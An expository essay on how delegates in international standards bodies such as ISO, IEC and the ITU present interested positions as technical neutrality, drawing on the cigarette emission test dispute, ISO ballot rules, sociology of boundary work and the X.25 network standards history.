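# Claims of technical neutrality as a negotiating strategy in international AI standards bodies

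## How international standards bodies reach decisions

International standards bodies write agreed technical documents for use across borders, such as those specifying the dimensions of a shipping container, the format of a text file or the way a laboratory tests a product. Governments, companies and engineers negotiate these documents, and the results can determine which products reach a market and who earns money from them. Yet delegates tend to argue as if only engineering were at issue. A neutrality claim is a statement that a position follows from engineering or science alone and favours nobody. Such a claim may be true and still serve the interests of whoever makes it. The bodies' own procedures explain much of why delegates make such claims.

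European Union law limits emissions from one cigarette to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide. To check a brand, a laboratory puts it in a smoking machine and follows methods published by ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. The machine leaves open the small ventilation holes that manufacturers put in the filter, so air dilutes the smoke. Smokers cover those holes with their lips and fingers, and they take larger and more frequent puffs than the machine does. For these reasons, the Dutch public health institute, RIVM (2023), concluded in *Comparison between WHO Intense method and ISO method* that the ISO method underestimates what smokers inhale. RIVM also tested 100 brands with a stricter Canadian method. Emissions from every brand were at least twice the manufacturer's declared figures, and some were more than twenty times as high.

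In 2018 a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking asked the national product safety authority to enforce the limits on cigarette emissions. The authority refused, and the case went to court, where Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and other manufacturers took part, as the National Committee Against Smoking (2026) reported in *Cigarette emissions*. The foundation lost the main point in April 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026), in *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, the foundation had been able to read the ISO standards and so could not rely on any other method to get cigarettes off the market. The foundation's news site, TabakNee (2026), reports in *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* that the Dutch authority and the health ministry agree in principle that the prescribed method is inadequate.

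Critics charge that the tobacco companies developed the machine method unilaterally in CORESTA, their joint research organisation. Baker (2014), in *The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology*, answers that the charge rests on a few selective quotations from company memos. Whoever is right about the origin, the ISO figure is not false, because it is a repeatable measurement of what a machine draws through an open filter. The Canadian figure is also a repeatable measurement. Measurement cannot settle which figure to use, though the choice can determine whether a cigarette is legal.

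### How a voluntary document gains force

A standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use and that a recognised body has approved by consensus. It is not binding on its own, and ISO has no inspectors and cannot fine a company. A standard gains force when other people decide to rely on it.

Standards most commonly become binding through contracts. A hospital or ministry writes a standard into its tender, and a supplier that signs must comply or break the contract. The buyer often also requires a certificate from an outside auditor, and a firm without one cannot bid.

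Legislation goes further, as in the tobacco case, where the EU directive sets the limits and refers to ISO for the method. In *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the Court had already held that the ISO method bound manufacturers but not the public generally, because the EU had never published it in its Official Journal. The 2026 judgment added that people must have free access to such standards and that the EU must bear the cost. The two main European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC (2026), welcomed the judgment and noted that it left the copyright in standards untouched. The EU also commissions its own standards, called harmonised standards, to support laws such as the AI Act.

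The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges governments to use international standards as a basis for regulation, but gives them some flexibility in which standard they choose and how they use it (Wijkström and McDaniels, *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*, 2013). A government that wants a stricter rule than the international one may have to justify it to its trading partners. A delegation that gets its preferred text into an international standard therefore gains some influence over the laws of countries that never agreed with it.

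The agreement contains no list of approved bodies. In 2000 the WTO committee responsible for it settled on six principles for judging whether a standard counts as international, and ISO/IEC (2026) repeat them at the front of their Directives, the rulebook for their committees:

- transparency, so that outsiders can see what work is under way and comment on it;
- openness of membership to the relevant bodies of all WTO members;
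- impartiality and consensus, so that the process does not favour a particular supplier, country or region;
- effectiveness and relevance to regulatory and market needs;
- coherence with the work of other international bodies;
- a development dimension, meaning real opportunities for developing countries to take part.

The principle of impartiality applies to how a standard is made, and it allows standards that cost some firms more than others, as almost all do. But if a body's process looked biased, the international status of its documents would be in doubt, and so would their weight in trade law. Standards bodies therefore have their own reason to prefer that members argue their disputes in technical terms.

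### Who sits and who decides

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are federations of national bodies, one for each country. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), for example, represents the United States in ISO. Companies have no vote and work through their national body. A national body may join any committee as a participating member (P-member), with a duty to vote, or as an observer, with the right to attend and comment. A P-member that fails to vote and does not respond to a reminder becomes an observer. In joint ISO and IEC committees, each country has one vote.

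Each delegation is backed by a committee at home. The Bureau of Indian Standards, for instance, forms India's opinion on international AI drafts in a "mirror committee" called LITD 30. The Directives require every national body to establish its "technical standpoint" early, taking account of all the interests concerned in its country. Firms, ministries and consumer groups therefore bargain at home before the international meeting, where their delegation presents the result as a technical position.

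Working groups of experts draft the standards. National bodies appoint these experts, who then act in a personal capacity and do not officially represent anyone. Chairs and secretariats must act "in a purely international capacity" and set aside any national position. These rules sensibly discourage open partisanship, but they also mean that an expert whose employer would gain from a clause has no official standing to argue for the employer's interest and has to argue that the clause is better.

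SC 42, the committee for artificial intelligence, sits under JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology. JTC 1 resolved to create it at a 2017 plenary in Vladivostok, and it first met in April 2018. In late 2024, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), its chair was Wael William Diab, an American who had held the post from the start, and ANSI supplied the committee manager. The conveners of its five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. In December 2020, ISO counted 31 participating members and six published standards. By June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed more than forty published documents, on subjects from data quality to the controllability of automated systems. Guidance on human oversight had reached its final ballot, and a specification on red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) was at an early stage. One published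 standard sets requirements for the firms that audit and certify AI management systems, and through this certification the committee's documents end up in purchasing contracts.

CEN and CENELEC have members in 34 European countries and also work through national bodies. They weight votes on European standards by country size. Once a standard is approved, members must adopt it nationally and withdraw conflicting national standards. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, cooperates with SC 42 under a standing agreement between ISO and CEN.

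The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, is a body of states, but companies can join as sector members, which lets them submit proposals and sit in the study groups that draft its standards. The ITU's standardisation arm uses a slower approval process for texts with policy or regulatory implications, in which member states alone decide, and a faster one for other texts, in which sector members also review the draft. Whether a text is classed as technical therefore affects whether companies have a say in its approval.

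The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the core protocols of the internet, has no formal membership and takes no binding votes. Anyone may join a mailing list, and participants speak as individuals rather than for their employers. The chairs of a working group declare "rough consensus" once the group has properly considered the objections, even if some objectors remain unhappy. Arguments matter more than head counts, so one engineer who has found a real flaw can hold up a draft that a large majority likes, and widespread dislike alone may not be enough to block one.

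### What counts as consensus

An ISO or IEC standard passes through a fixed series of drafts. A working group writes the first draft. The committee then circulates a committee draft for comment, normally for eight weeks, and revises it until the chair finds consensus among the participating members (P-members). All national bodies then vote on an enquiry draft for twelve weeks. If the text needs further technical changes, they usually also vote on a final draft for six weeks.

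Consensus in this system means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity, without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The 2026 Directives leave the judgement entirely to the committee's leadership, who also decide, case by case, which interests count as "concerned". If they find that an objection does not come from an important part of those interests, they record it and carry on. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they need not succeed. If it is unclear whether a revised draft has consensus, a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting may be enough to move it forward. The objector has no veto but can appeal.

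This gives a chair considerable discretion. A large manufacturer will rarely have trouble being counted as an important part of the concerned interests in a standard for its own products, but a patients' group or a civil liberties organisation may have to argue that it qualifies before anyone weighs its objection. Under the Directives, the committee stage ends when the committee has resolved all "technical issues", which leaves it unclear how any other kind of issue should be treated.

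### The ballot

Enquiry drafts and final drafts must pass the same two voting tests, set out in clauses 2.6.3 and 2.7.3 of the 2026 Directives respectively. At least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members must be in favour, and no more than one quarter of all votes cast, including those of national bodies outside the committee, may be negative. Neither test counts abstentions or negative votes "not accompanied by any comments of a technical nature". Earlier editions also excluded negative votes without technical reasons.

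Suppose that 30 P-members vote on a draft, 21 in favour and nine against, and no other national body votes. The draft passes the first test with 70% in favour but fails the second because 30% of the votes are negative. Now suppose that two of the nine gave only ethical grounds, such as that nobody should build the kind of system the draft describes, and that their votes are not counted.

| Negative votes counted | Votes in favour | Share in favour | Share against | Result |
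|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 21 | 70% | 30% | fails |
| 8 | 21 | 72.4% | 27.6% | fails |
| 7 | 21 | 75% | 25% | passes |

Every country holds the same position in the first row and the last. When only P-members vote, a draft needs at least three votes in favour for every countable vote against, so 21 supporters can carry it against at most seven countable opponents. The draft would have failed if even one of the two ethical objectors had attached a technical comment.

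Ballots can come close to these limits. In 2007 national bodies voted on Office Open XML, a file format that Microsoft had developed for its office software. The industry association Ecma had submitted it to JTC 1 on a fast track. The draft received 53% of P-member votes in favour and 26% of all votes against, according to ISO's announcement, which Cover Pages preserves as *Ballot Close on ISO/IEC DIS 29500* (2007). It failed both tests, the second by one percentage point. The votes came with 3,500 comments, in which an opponent could ask for changes in return for its vote. A meeting in Geneva reduced these to just over 1,000 issues, discussed those that national bodies treated as priorities and dealt with the rest by voting. National bodies then had 30 days to change their votes, and enough did so for the draft to pass, with 75% of P-member votes in favour and 14% of all votes against (ISO,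 2008).

Neither clause defines "technical", so someone has to judge whether a comment qualifies. If a national body votes against a draft and its comments are "not clearly of a technical nature", the committee manager must contact it within two weeks of the close of the ballot. If they cannot agree, the question goes to the technical management board, which oversees all committees. This judgement can decide a vote, and it is an example of what sociologists call "boundary work", the drawing of a line between the technical and the political.

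A company can also earn royalties from its competitors by persuading the committee that its patented invention is technically necessary. In exceptional situations, the Directives allow a standard that nobody can follow without using a patented invention, "if technical reasons justify such a step". The patent holder must normally offer licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, but it may still charge for them.

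When national bodies vote on the text of an ISO or IEC standard, only those voting against it must give a technical reason for their vote to count. A country can support a draft because its largest exporter wrote it, and its vote counts in full without any explanation. By contrast, when national bodies vote on whether to set up a new technical committee, both yes and no votes need a written justification to count. An objector's stated reason for opposing a draft need not be its real one. A delegation that thinks emotion recognition at work is an affront to dignity can write that the draft specifies no validated test of accuracy. That may well be true, and it keeps the vote in the count, but the drafters can then fix the problem without addressing the original objection.

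## What a claim of neutrality does in a negotiation

In 1986 a Japanese consumer safety association adopted a standard for skis at the request of the country's young ski industry. No foreign manufacturer's skis met the design it prescribed, so none could carry the association's safety seal. The official reason was that Japanese snow was "different", which would make imported skis unsafe. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) gives the case as an example of a standard meant to protect domestic producers. The ski makers could not easily have asked for a safety rule by saying they wanted less competition, but the claim about snow gave the association a reason it could state in public. It also left foreign firms to prove that their skis were safe on Japanese slopes.

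Probably few people outside Japan believed the story about the snow. Most neutrality claims are harder to judge because the speaker knows the subject well and is at least partly right. Sociologists of science have studied how people come to accept such claims as technical, and political scientists have studied what the parties stand to gain or lose from them.

### Drawing the line around the technical

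The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary work" in a 1983 article on how scientists separate science from other activities. One of his cases is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science. Tyndall described science as practical, empirical and useful when he argued against the clergy, but as theoretical and disinterested when he argued against engineers and mechanics, who had a better claim to usefulness. Both descriptions have some truth, but Gieryn argues that Tyndall drew the boundary of science in a different place depending on whom he needed to exclude.

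A delegation to a standards body that wants a clause to pass may call the objections to it policy questions, which governments should settle elsewhere. The same delegation may argue that a policy question is partly technical when it dislikes a clause. Under the ISO and IEC rule on negative votes, whether an objection counts as technical can decide a ballot. Scholars of food standards have described similar arguments over which concerns count as science.

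Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) offers an explanation for why these bodies rely so heavily on technical justification. The historian argues that officials turn to strict numerical rules when they are too weak to have outsiders trust their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed increasingly formal cost-benefit calculations to defend its dams and flood works against railways, electricity companies and rival agencies. French state engineers, whose elite standing was secure, also calculated a great deal but kept more room for discretion. ISO fits this account well because it cannot compel anyone to use its documents. The smoking machine produces the kind of number Porter had in mind, one that no official has to defend as a personal opinion.

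Even such a number can reflect a choice about whose needs count. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue this in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classification systems. One of their cases is a standard list of nursing tasks. Its designers wanted hospitals to recognise work that records had left out, but the more of the work they listed, the more closely managers could monitor it. In a simpler example, a standard for a crash-test dummy has to specify its height and weight, as Büthe and Mattli mention. A manufacturer that designs a car to pass the test will tend to protect people of about that size best. Every measurement in the test may be correct, but somebody still had to choose the dummy's size.

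Lawrence Busch, a sociologist who studied agricultural standards, extended the point from things to people. A grading standard for apples also sorts growers into those who can meet it and those who cannot. Busch and Allison Loconto described standardising as a set of "highly political attempts to remove politics from the exchange process". *The Politics of International Standardization* (Bjørkholt, 2025), a political science dissertation at the University of Oslo, quotes the phrase and contrasts it with ISO's definition of a standard as "a formula describing the best way to do something". If a standard is by definition the best way, anyone who still objects to it after publication seems to be objecting to competent practice.

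### Agreeing to have a standard, disagreeing on which

Sociologists can explain why a technical argument sounds legitimate, but what it can gain for the person who makes it depends on what the parties want. Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) examined disputes over the radio spectrum and international telecommunications. All states would have been worse off without common rules. Many sets of rules would have worked, but states disagreed over which to adopt because each set favoured some of them more than others. Krasner found that relative bargaining power mainly determined the outcome.

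Game theorists represent such a dispute with a table of payoffs. The numbers below come from Bjørkholt. Country 1 has built its industry around standard A and Country 2 around standard B. Each cell lists Country 1's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| | Country 2 uses A | Country 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 uses A** | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Country 1 uses B** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

If each country keeps its own standard, both get 2, because neither has to convert its factories but their products do not work together. If both use A, Country 1 gets 4 and Country 2 gets 3, even after paying to convert. If both use B, the payoffs are reversed. Either agreement is stable, because a country that abandoned it alone would fall from 4 to 1 or from 3 to 2. Nothing in the table favours A over B, so the result depends on something else, such as which country moves first.

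Now suppose that Country 1 persuades Country 2 that A is the better design, so that both expect 4 from sharing A and only 3 from sharing B. They have nothing left to bargain over, and Country 2 loses its grounds for asking for something in return, such as cheap patent licences or a longer transition. The persuasion helps both countries if A really is better. Otherwise, Country 2 has accepted 3 when it might have had 4, and it may never find out.

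Converting to a new standard can be expensive. Bjørkholt, drawing on Marc Levinson's history of the shipping container, recounts how an ISO committee settled on container lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet. The original container companies were using lengths of 24 and 35 feet and had to convert at substantial cost. After hard disputes over patents, the committee also chose an American design over a British one for the corner fittings that cranes use to lift containers. Some of the approved sizes proved uneconomic, and shippers later abandoned them. But the standard gave leasing companies enough confidence to invest heavily, and it helped make container shipping a worldwide system. The losers went along with the standard because an imperfect one was worth far more than none.

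### Technical reason or power

In the subtitle of *Setting International Standards* (2003), Mattli and Büthe ask whether "technological rationality" or the "primacy of power" decides contests over standards. The sociologists Thomas Loya and John Boli had argued for technological rationality in 1999. In their view, engineers share universal knowledge and a commitment to using it rationally, and international standards organisations keep the rivalry between states out of the standards they produce. Realists in international relations instead expect powerful states to get the standards that suit them.

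Mattli and Büthe explain influence by domestic institutions. In most European countries, a single national body brings the interested parties together and settles their differences before the international meeting. In the United States, many trade associations and professional societies write competing standards, and no central body is strong enough to make them agree. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Büthe and Mattli conclude that influence comes from providing timely information and presenting a unified position, rather than from a state's economic power.

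Büthe and Mattli's survey of manufacturing firms in 2001 and 2002 fits this account. In it, 87% of American respondents and 95% of European ones expected more standards to be developed internationally. The vast majority of Europeans thought this desirable, but the Americans were almost evenly split. Opinions about a system are weaker evidence than its results, though it makes sense that firms would welcome a system in which their national bodies do well.

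A delegation will struggle to present its position as plain engineering if engineers from its own country contradict it. In their Regulatory Review article *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), Büthe and Mattli describe international standard-setting as a political process in which "the politics are conducted in technical language".

Committee seats are easier to count than influence. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (Barrett, 2024) compiles figures for ISO and IEC, which together produce most international product standards. China held 21 leadership positions in ISO's committees and working groups in 1998 and 373 in 2023, the third-highest total. By 2024 it was a participating member of 763 ISO committees and subcommittees, more than any major Western country, and of 195 of the 216 at IEC. India, with a comparable population,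 held 24 leadership positions at ISO and none at IEC.

Even so, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, held 84% of ISO's leadership positions in 2023 and more than 90% of IEC's committee secretariats in 2024. Countries outside both China and the OECD held 4.5% of the positions at ISO. Barrett also compared leadership with patents and scientific articles, and found that China has fewer positions than its output would suggest while European countries have more.

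A secretariat is valuable because it manages the agenda and the flow of documents. Switzerland has run ISO's committee on watches and clocks since 1964. Barrett cautions that a small, well-prepared delegation can achieve more than a large one, and that nobody can measure national influence properly while voting patterns and submissions are unpublished.

### How far to believe an endorsement

Delegates know that their colleagues have interests, so they have reason to discount what those colleagues say. An invented example, much simpler than any real committee, shows how much they have reason to discount it.

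Suppose a proposal is equally likely to be technically better or worse than the existing text. A delegate who knows which it is can endorse it as better engineering. Honest delegates do so only when it is better, while interested delegates always do so because the proposal helps their employer or country. The listener knows the share of delegates who are honest, *h*, but not which delegates are honest.

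Take 100 proposals, and let *h* be 0.2. Honest delegates handle 20 of them and endorse the 10 that are better. Interested delegates handle the other 80 and endorse them all, though only 40 are better. The listener hears 90 endorsements, of which 50 are correct, and should therefore believe each one with a probability of 56%. The general formula is

probability that the proposal is better = 0.5 / (1 − 0.5*h*).

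The top of the fraction is the chance that the proposal is better, in which case every delegate endorses it. The bottom is the total chance of hearing an endorsement. If *h* rises to 0.6, the probability rises to 71%. If nobody is honest, the listener learns nothing from the endorsement and the probability stays at 50%.

In this example, endorsing a proposal raises the listener's confidence that it is better only from 50% to 56%, but declining to endorse it lowers that confidence to zero, because only an honest delegate with a worse proposal ever declines. A delegate who says "this text suits our industry, and I can't tell you it is better" has therefore ended its chances. Neutrality claims can become routine in this way even when everyone discounts them.

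Independent checking would do more than appeals to honesty to make endorsements reliable. Suppose an outside laboratory tests every endorsed proposal, never rejects a better one, and catches some share, *c*, of the worse ones. If an endorsed proposal passes, the probability that it is one of the better ones is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − *h*)(1 − *c*)).

| Share of honest delegates | No check | Check catches half of the worse proposals | Check catches nine in ten |
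|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 71% | 93% |
| 0.6 | 71% | 83% | 96% |

When few delegates are honest, a test that catches only half of the bad proposals helps the listener as much as tripling the number of honest delegates. If delegates also lose credibility when a proposal they endorsed fails, some of those with a stake in the outcome will stop endorsing weak proposals, which helps the listener further.

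Both *h* and *c* are hard to know in real committees. Public data record the experts' country rather than their employer. Barrett points out that one multinational company could support experts on several national delegations, so apparent agreement between countries may partly be agreement within a firm. In a 2016 survey of German electrical and machinery manufacturers, which Bjørkholt cites, Knut Blind and Axel Mangelsdorf found that the firms' main aim in standards work was to prevent mandatory regulation, followed by getting their own interests into the text. Both aims ranked above finding technical solutions. A firm with such aims may still tell the truth about its design, so the survey does not give a value for *h*, but it is a reason not to assume a high one.

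Checking a claim also takes money and expertise, and the delegations that lack them are the least likely to challenge it. Olle Sturén, an early head of ISO, remarked that someone unsure of the technology might "hesitate before contributing the mildest comment".

The illustration also depends on "better" meaning the same thing to everyone. In the dispute between standards A and B, a laboratory could establish whether A is faster or safer, but not which country should pay to convert.

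### Evidence from ISO as a whole

Much of the research on politics in standards bodies consists of single-case studies, and scholars may have picked the most quarrelsome committees. Bjørkholt instead collected data on all of ISO from its website and archived copies of its pages. The database covers standards published since 1951 and committee membership since the early 2000s. The archive has gaps, so Bjørkholt had to estimate about 28% of the participation records. The method was nearly 90% accurate when checked.

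Part of the dissertation is about how ISO justifies its standards. Technocratic legitimation appeals to the expertise behind a rule or how well it solves a problem, while democratic legitimation appeals to who took part in making it or the rights it protects. Bjørkholt used a language model to sort standards into "physical" ones, such as those for materials or file formats, and "societal" ones, such as those for management, sustainability or working conditions. Bjørkholt then compared who sat on the committees and how ISO's news articles described the results.

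Committees whose members came from research-intensive countries produced more physical standards, while those with a wider mix of regions and sectors produced more societal ones. In articles that mentioned a physical standard, the share of sentences with a technocratic justification was about seven percentage points higher. Articles that mentioned a societal standard used more democratic vocabulary, by about three points on one measure. The pattern depends somewhat on the measure used. A list of technocratic words from patents showed a small difference, and a list from research papers showed none.

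ISO's 2010 guidance on social responsibility is the best-known example of the democratic approach. The International Labour Organization and the UN Global Compact had criticised ISO for taking on questions that normally belong to intergovernmental bodies. ISO responded by reserving places for fixed categories of stakeholders and issuing the text as guidance, without certification. Bjørkholt's scheme classes management system standards as societal, which would include the ISO and IEC standard for managing AI. A delegation that presents a clause in such a standard as pure engineering relies on a justification that ISO itself uses less for societal subjects.

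Another part of the dissertation tests whether relations between countries affect how fast committees work. Bjørkholt divided the length of each standard by the number of days from the project's approval to its registration for publication, a period that averages about two and a half years. The analysis covers standards from 2004 to 2021 and allows for differences between committees and years. Committees were slower where members imposed higher tariffs on one another: an increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, went with about 9% fewer pages per day. Where more members belonged to the same defensive alliances, an increase of the same relative size went with about 15% more. (The text gives these figures without a unit, but the tables imply percentages.)

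These were the only two of nine political and economic measures that were statistically significant at the 5% level. The estimates for trade agreements and strategic rivalries were in the expected direction but less certain. Differences in UN voting and in levels of democracy had no clear effect. Allies may also work faster for reasons that have little to do with geopolitics, such as a shared language or long acquaintance between their engineers, so Bjørkholt treats the results as approximations and makes no firm causal claim.

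In the dissertation, Bjørkholt also examined whether countries try to turn their own technology into international standards, by comparing the wording of each country's patent abstracts with that of ISO standards published the following year. The similarity score averaged 0.12, with a maximum of about 0.31. It was 0.009 higher in fields such as electronics, telecommunications and energy, whose technologies spread through the whole economy, than in other fields, a difference that just missed significance at the 5% level. Broader definitions of these fields gave differences of 0.010 and 0.021, both significant at that level.

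Bjørkholt reads this as evidence that countries push harder for their own technology where the stakes are higher. That may be right, but patents and standards in electronics may also share more vocabulary than those in textiles, regardless of lobbying. The speed results are stronger evidence that politics influences the committees. Neither dataset includes what delegates said in meetings, so neither can establish how often a technical argument was a pretext.

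### When the experts are right

Loya and Boli's view is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. Many choices in standards are like choosing which side of the road to drive on, where nobody minds much as long as everyone does the same. In others, one design is better for everyone, and engineers who talk for long enough will probably find it. For example, soon after approving the corner fittings, the container committee realised that it had specified what the fittings looked like but not the loads they had to withstand. It issued a new standard little more than a year later, though owners then had to weld new fittings onto thousands of containers at a cost of millions of dollars. If existing investments had decided the matter, the committee would have kept the original standard.

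Firms that use the system also tend to trust it. In 2021, at the direction of Congress, the US standards agency NIST commissioned a study of Chinese influence on standards for new technologies. According to Barrett, American companies judged the rules and safeguards of ISO and IEC to be substantially robust. The study concluded that Chinese state-backed participants had gained little effective influence despite their growing numbers. As incumbents, American companies may be content with rules that have served them well, but they also had good reason to complain about China if they had seen a problem.

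A listener who treats every technical argument as disguised interest will reject good designs along with bad ones. Saying openly that standards are political may have another drawback. *Can AI Standards Have Politics?* (Solow-Niederman, 2023) uses examples from the European Union, China and the United States to argue that AI standards are neither objective nor neutral, because people with particular incentives make value choices in writing them. Yet standards are attractive as soft law because they seem to offer a single best formula that anyone can adopt. Solow-Niederman warns that the formula may become less useful once people recognise the choices in it.

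Governments have begun to run this risk themselves. Barrett notes that the 2023 US strategy on standards for critical technologies calls for standards that are technologically sound and that "reflect our values". It also describes good-faith engagement on the technical merits as vital to standards bodies.

How much the admission discourages adoption probably depends on why people adopt the standard. In the dispute between A and B, Country 2 gains by joining Country 1 on A even if it knows that A won through bargaining, since it gets 3 instead of 2. Likewise, a container line doesn't need to believe that 40 feet is the ideal length to use that standard. But a country loses much less by writing its own test of whether an AI system treats people fairly. Its main reason to adopt the international test is the belief that experts have found the right answer, and that belief is harder to sustain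 once the experts say that they also had to choose between values.

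## Telephone carriers, computer makers and the first network standards

A telephone call reserves a line for as long as it lasts, which wastes capacity when computers send data in short bursts with long silences between them. In the 1960s Paul Baran in the United States and Donald Davies in Britain independently devised an alternative called packet switching. The sending computer cuts a message into small blocks, or packets, which share the lines with packets from other computers, and the receiving computer puts the message back together. By the early 1970s many telephone engineers and computer scientists agreed that this was the better way to carry data, but they disagreed about how to divide the work between the network and the computers.

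### Two ways to send a packet

In a virtual circuit, the calling computer first requests a connection from the network. The switches select a path, reserve capacity along it and assign the connection a short number. Every packet then follows that path in order, identified only by that number. If the receiver falls behind, the network slows the sender down.

A datagram is a packet that carries the full addresses of sender and receiver and is routed separately from other packets. Datagrams from the same message may take different routes, arrive in the wrong order or be lost when a switch runs out of memory. The computers at either end have to detect missing packets and resend them.

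With virtual circuits, a telephone carrier can see who opened a connection and how much data went through it, and can charge for both. With datagrams, it mostly rents out capacity, and the owners of the computers control the rest. *Circuits virtuels et datagrammes* (Schafer, 2007), a history of the dispute in France, describes a telecommunications administration anxious not to become a mere supplier of lines. Large French customers, including the bank Société Générale and the electricity company EDF, were already considering a shared network of their own on leased lines. The administration preferred virtual circuits because they controlled traffic better and because datagrams seemed harder to bill.

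### Were virtual circuits more reliable?

The carriers' main public argument was reliability. Rémi Després, the main designer of the French public network Transpac, told Schafer (2012) in *An Interview with Rémi Després* that business customers would not give up their leased lines for a service that discarded packets when it was busy. A virtual circuit could make the sender wait, so it lost data only when equipment or a line failed.

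Després also argued that datagrams wasted expensive capacity, since most packets at the time held only a few characters. On Cyclades, a rival French research network, each packet needed six bytes for the addresses of its sender and receiver. A packet on a virtual circuit needed two for its connection number. Ignoring the rest of the header, addressing took up 86% of a datagram carrying one typed character, against 67% of the equivalent packet on a virtual circuit. With 255 characters, the most that Cyclades allowed, the shares were 2.3% and 0.8%. The argument was sound for the terminals of 1975 but, as Després acknowledges, became much weaker as packets grew.

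The claim about reliability was true only in a narrower sense than it sounded, because switches could still fail and a computer that needed all its data to arrive had to check delivery itself. Louis Pouzin, who led Cyclades, saw no technical reason for two layers of checks when one was enough, according to History of Computer Communications. Virtual circuits also tied up memory in the switches. A participant in *History from 1960s to 2025 (ARPANET to TCP)*, a mailing-list discussion, recalls that Peter Denning had shown in 1968 that a shared pool of memory could be at least a thousand times smaller than fixed allocations.

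Larry Roberts's choice of virtual circuits for Telenet, a commercial service, is good evidence for the carriers' side, because he had previously directed the ARPANET, the US military's pioneering research network. Després and Pouzin interpreted the choice differently, and both may be right. Després took it as confirmation that paying customers needed virtual circuits. Pouzin thought Roberts had merely seen that Americans still found something resembling a leased line reassuring.

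Operators of public data networks later objected that TCP/IP, the datagram system on which the internet runs, gave them too little control over network operations. *The First Network Neutrality Debate* (Technology Liberation Front, 2007) quotes the historian Janet Abbate's description of this objection in *Inventing the Internet*. It was a more candid argument than the one about reliability, but both concerned the network's ability to hold back a sender, which prevents losses and also lets the operator decide how fast customers may send.

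### How the carriers adopted X.25

The decision fell to the CCITT, the ITU's committee for telephone and telegraph standards, where only national administrations could vote. In 1975 an international group of computer scientists, including Pouzin and the American Vint Cerf, submitted a datagram protocol (a set of rules for exchanging data). *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) recounts that the CCITT rejected it as too risky and untested. Pouzin remarked that the committee accepted packet switching only "as long as it looks just like circuit switching".

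Looking for allies, Després sketched a common design with a Canadian engineer, Tony Rybczynski. The Canadian carriers had favoured datagrams, but above all they wanted a public standard that could compete with IBM's. Telenet joined the French and Canadians. Neither the Canadians nor Telenet had a vote, so the French needed the British Post Office, which had come to favour datagrams through a European research network that used them. The carriers then chose the French technology for Euronet, a data network for the European Community, and by Després's account the British were strongly in favour of virtual circuits the next day.

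At a CCITT meeting in March 1976, many delegations were surprised to receive a finished specification. Després spent the weekend working through their objections. Two colleagues copied out clean English and French versions by hand on Sunday night, and on Monday the meeting approved the text unanimously. A plenary confirmed it that autumn as Recommendation X.25, according to Schafer.

The CCITT had turned down datagrams as untested, yet it approved a text whose final wording was a few hours old. Trial networks had shown that virtual circuits worked, but Cyclades had been demonstrating datagrams since early 1974. Caution was reasonable for carriers about to sell a public service, but the CCITT applied it more strictly to datagrams than to virtual circuits.

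The datagram camp had commercial motives too. France's industry ministry, which backed Cyclades, wanted the European research network to buy the Mitra 15, a French computer. Its representative, Maurice Allègre, first persuaded the other countries to choose datagrams over a British specification that would have required British equipment, then negotiated the purchase of the Mitra. French officials were promoting datagrams in one forum and virtual circuits in another, and French manufacturers stood to gain from both.

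Schafer concludes from this history that the idea of a "best technical solution" is untenable. That goes a little too far, because engineers could measure lost packets, wasted capacity and memory. But they could not decide by measurement whether the carrier or the computer's owner should be in charge.

X.25 served the carriers well. Transpac opened in December 1978 and grew from 640 subscribers in 1979 to 21,650 at the end of 1984. It later carried the traffic of Minitel, the home terminals that the French telephone service gave away. The CCITT added a datagram option to X.25 in 1980 at the request of the United States, but nobody implemented it, and the committee abandoned it four years later.

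### Openness as a strategy

Other computer makers worried about IBM as well as the carriers. In 1974 IBM launched Systems Network Architecture to connect its own machines, and the design dominated large companies' networks for decades, according to the Computer History Museum. In 1977 representatives of the British computer industry asked ISO to set up a committee on standards for "open working", as opposed to the "closed" systems of the time. The request led to the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) project. Russell judges that the word "open" was as much strategic as technical, since the project's sponsors wanted to compete with IBM and the telephone monopolies.

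Openness was a neutrality claim that was hard to oppose. The claim was also largely true, because a common standard would help anyone who owned machines from several makers. General Motors, which had dozens of plants and hundreds of suppliers using mostly incompatible equipment, became one of OSI's leading supporters. The committee's chair, the American database expert Charles Bachman, divided the work of a network into seven layers, from the cables at the bottom to applications such as email at the top. Separate committees could then write a standard for each layer.

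Open participation also let in the companies that OSI was meant to challenge. John Day, a member of the US delegation, recalled that IBM's representatives skilfully intervened in disputes between the others: "IBM played them like a violin." The carriers also took part and argued for virtual circuits. Neither camp would give way, so OSI included both designs as options. This outcome is close to the cell in the payoff table for standards A and B where each country keeps its own standard and both get 2.

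The options made OSI larger and harder to implement. European standards bodies then tried to simplify it by defining subsets for particular uses. Marc Levilion of IBM France told Schafer that this work, partly subsidised by the European Commission, delayed OSI further and created new incompatibilities. Levilion worked for a rival of the project, but had also been responsible for IBM's part in it.

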